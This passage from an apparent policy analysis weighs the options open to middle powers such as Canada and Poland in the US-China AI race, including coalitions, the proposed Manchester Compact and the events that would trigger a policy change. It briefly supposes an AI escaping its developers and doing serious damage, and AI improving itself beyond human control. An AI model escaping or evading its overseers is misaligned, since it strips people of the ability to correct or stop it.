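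Canada has tried a limited version. In January 2026 it agreed to let in up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola. Within days Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada went further. The deal gave Canadian farmers a customer without giving Beijing any control over Canadian computers, and a later government could easily undo it. Letting China buy better chipmaking machines would be a much worse concession, because China would keep the chips it made with them.

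A democracy that moves closer to China assumes that Beijing would not use the new dependence against it, as it has used trade against Norway, Australia and Lithuania. The democracy would know it was wrong if China held up rare earth licenses or stopped buying its goods over something a minister had said.

### Build jointly with other middle powers

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known case for a coalition in Davos in January 2026, a few days after Trump had announced tariffs over Greenland. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) prints the speech in full. Carney said that compliance would not keep countries safe, though many hoped it would. He argued that middle powers that negotiate alone with a superpower do so "from weakness" and compete with each other to be the most accommodating. Sharing the cost of protection, he said, would be cheaper than each country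 protecting itself separately. He wanted a different coalition for each problem. On AI, he said democracies should cooperate so that nobody has to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the largest cloud companies).

Canada and Germany launched a coalition of this kind, the Sovereign Technology Alliance, three weeks later, on 14 February in Munich (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In March, Norway agreed to explore joining (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). In early November, Canada's AI minister also met ministers from France and the Netherlands and the head of Switzerland's federal chancellery (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s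 international AI partnerships*, 2026).

Canada and Germany have promised money, but little compared with the cost of a frontier data center. In September they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026), a nonprofit that the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a safer kind of AI. LawZero will open a Berlin office and use Canadian computers, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). In October Canada said it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian maker of language models that has merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The two commitments total at most C$1.9 billion, or about €1.2 billion, which is roughly 4 percent of the cost of a €30 billion frontier data center.

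Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The Cohere deal gives the objection some force, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the American chipmaker Nvidia among the other investors. But governments are also customers, which may be their greater strength.

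Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. Brookings estimates that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

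It hopes to fill part of the gap with orders. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they committed 1 percent of that to joint AI projects, the projects would have

0.01 × €2,000 billion = €20 billion a year

in sales, twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. A company with firm orders can borrow against them, as the aircraft maker Airbus did. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American companies. International procurement rules limit how far governments can favor their own suppliers, though they allow exceptions for security.

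One possible starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing AI for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still delay it. Brookings expects the United States to react to any serious coalition, perhaps by setting new conditions on chip licenses or applying pressure through military ties. It recommends stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

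The members would also have to trust one another, and Japan and South Korea do not fully trust each other over technology. The first results should come in 2028, when Noetra expects to have a general model and the EU's first gigafactories should open. If the coalition has produced more declarations than orders by then, it will be turning into another Gaia-X. LawZero is worth funding even then, because safer AI would help whoever leads.

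### The Manchester Compact and limits on the race

A government can also try to make the race less dangerous instead of changing who wins. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

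- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

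None of the four aims limits how fast companies may go or how powerful a model they may build, and nobody can yet promise to achieve the first. The institute itself told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A company could report every risk, admit every inspector and still build a system it could not control. The compact would set a real limit if it required developers who can't demonstrate control to stop.

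Reporting and inspection are still worth having, and they are easier to agree on. By the earlier formula, even a slight gain in safety could be worth more than a lot of help to one side.

The United States is harder to persuade than China. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and that September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". China signed the Paris declaration and says it wants global rules. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. But China gives up little by supporting an organization it leads, and few Chinese companies publish their safety tests. China would also probably want relief from chip controls in return for any limit on its models.

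Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Britain presents itself as an "honest broker". Its record is mixed, since it also refused to sign in Paris. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government wants an international agreement before passing its own AI law. Britain may therefore ask others to accept rules that it has not imposed on companies at home.

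The G20 includes both superpowers, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. A narrow agreement is more likely than a broad one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise to warn each other about an AI that had escaped its developers would be similar, because each side would benefit from the other's warning. A cap on the size of training runs would require much more trust, though inspectors could find the largest data centers in satellite images.

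Without waiting for Washington and Beijing, middle powers could refuse to buy any model, American or Chinese, unless its maker had let independent experts test it and promised to report serious incidents. They would get some models later as a result. If the G20 adopted the compact without inspections, or if more companies skipped the British institute's tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, diplomacy would be failing and purchasing rules would matter more.

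### How Poland and Canada could combine the policies

Poland borders Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, and in September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered its airspace. It hosts about 10,000 American troops and spends a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO country. Canada has no hostile neighbor by land, but the US president has talked of annexing it.

| | Poland | Canada |
|---|---|---|
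| Align with the United States | On defence and chip controls, in return for written guarantees | On shared air defence, and little beyond that |
| Buy from both | American models, with a European fallback | American models, with whichever open-weight fallback tests best |
| Move closer to China | Only as a bargaining tactic | In farm goods and cars, not in data centers |
| Build jointly | Join projects that have a product to buy | Lead |
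| Press for limits | Through the EU | In the G7 and G20 |

Poland has the stronger reason to align with the United States, because no European army could replace the American one soon and China supplies Russia's arms factories. But the Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 left Poland out of the favored group despite its loyalty, so Warsaw should get any promise of chips and models in writing. Piotr Dzierżanowski of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, another of Momtaz's seven experts, opposes closer economic ties with China except as a tactic. Even he thinks closer cooperation with China "will be a must" if the Western alliance keeps deteriorating.

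Canada has more reason to build with others, and it is already doing so. In October 2026 it launched an "Alliance for the Future" with the EU that includes joint work on cloud services, computing and models, according to their *Joint Statement* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing 'associate' EU membership* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney is also negotiating a formal status for Canada in the EU. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada's ambassador to the UN describes a policy of domestic capacity, targeted laws and a separate coalition for each issue. Canada still sends most of its exports to the United States, so it must avoid an open break with it.

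If Washington enforced the exclusivity in the draft letter, Poland would probably have to give up joint projects that the United States disliked. Canada would face a harder choice between its largest customer and the coalition it helped to start. Both could keep a fallback model on their own machines whatever Washington decided, because that doesn't require joining any group.

### When to change course

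A government should decide in advance which events would change its policy, because it will be under pressure to explain them away when they happen.

| Event | What to change |
|---|---|
| Washington cuts off allied users again, or lets Americans back in first | Move essential services to models held at home, and let chip controls lapse at the next renewal |
| Washington withholds chips from a country because it joined a joint project | Buy reserves of chips together, and stop treating Pax Silica as protection |
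| Chinese companies stop publishing their best models | Pay for a joint open-weight model before the old ones fall too far behind |
| China blockades Taiwan or openly arms Russia | Tighten chip controls and stop buying Chinese equipment |
| An AI escapes its developer and does serious damage | Put limits ahead of every other policy, whoever leads |
| An American president ignores a final court ruling or stays in office after losing | Stop any help that increases the American lead |

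The last event would be the hardest to judge from abroad, because the losing side often disputes a close election. A dispute that the courts settle is no reason for allies to change their policy. In December 2000, for example, the Supreme Court ended the recount in Florida, and Al Gore conceded to George W. Bush the next day. Allied governments could watch whether the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027, can make officials testify, and whether the winner of the 2028 election takes office on 20 January 2029.
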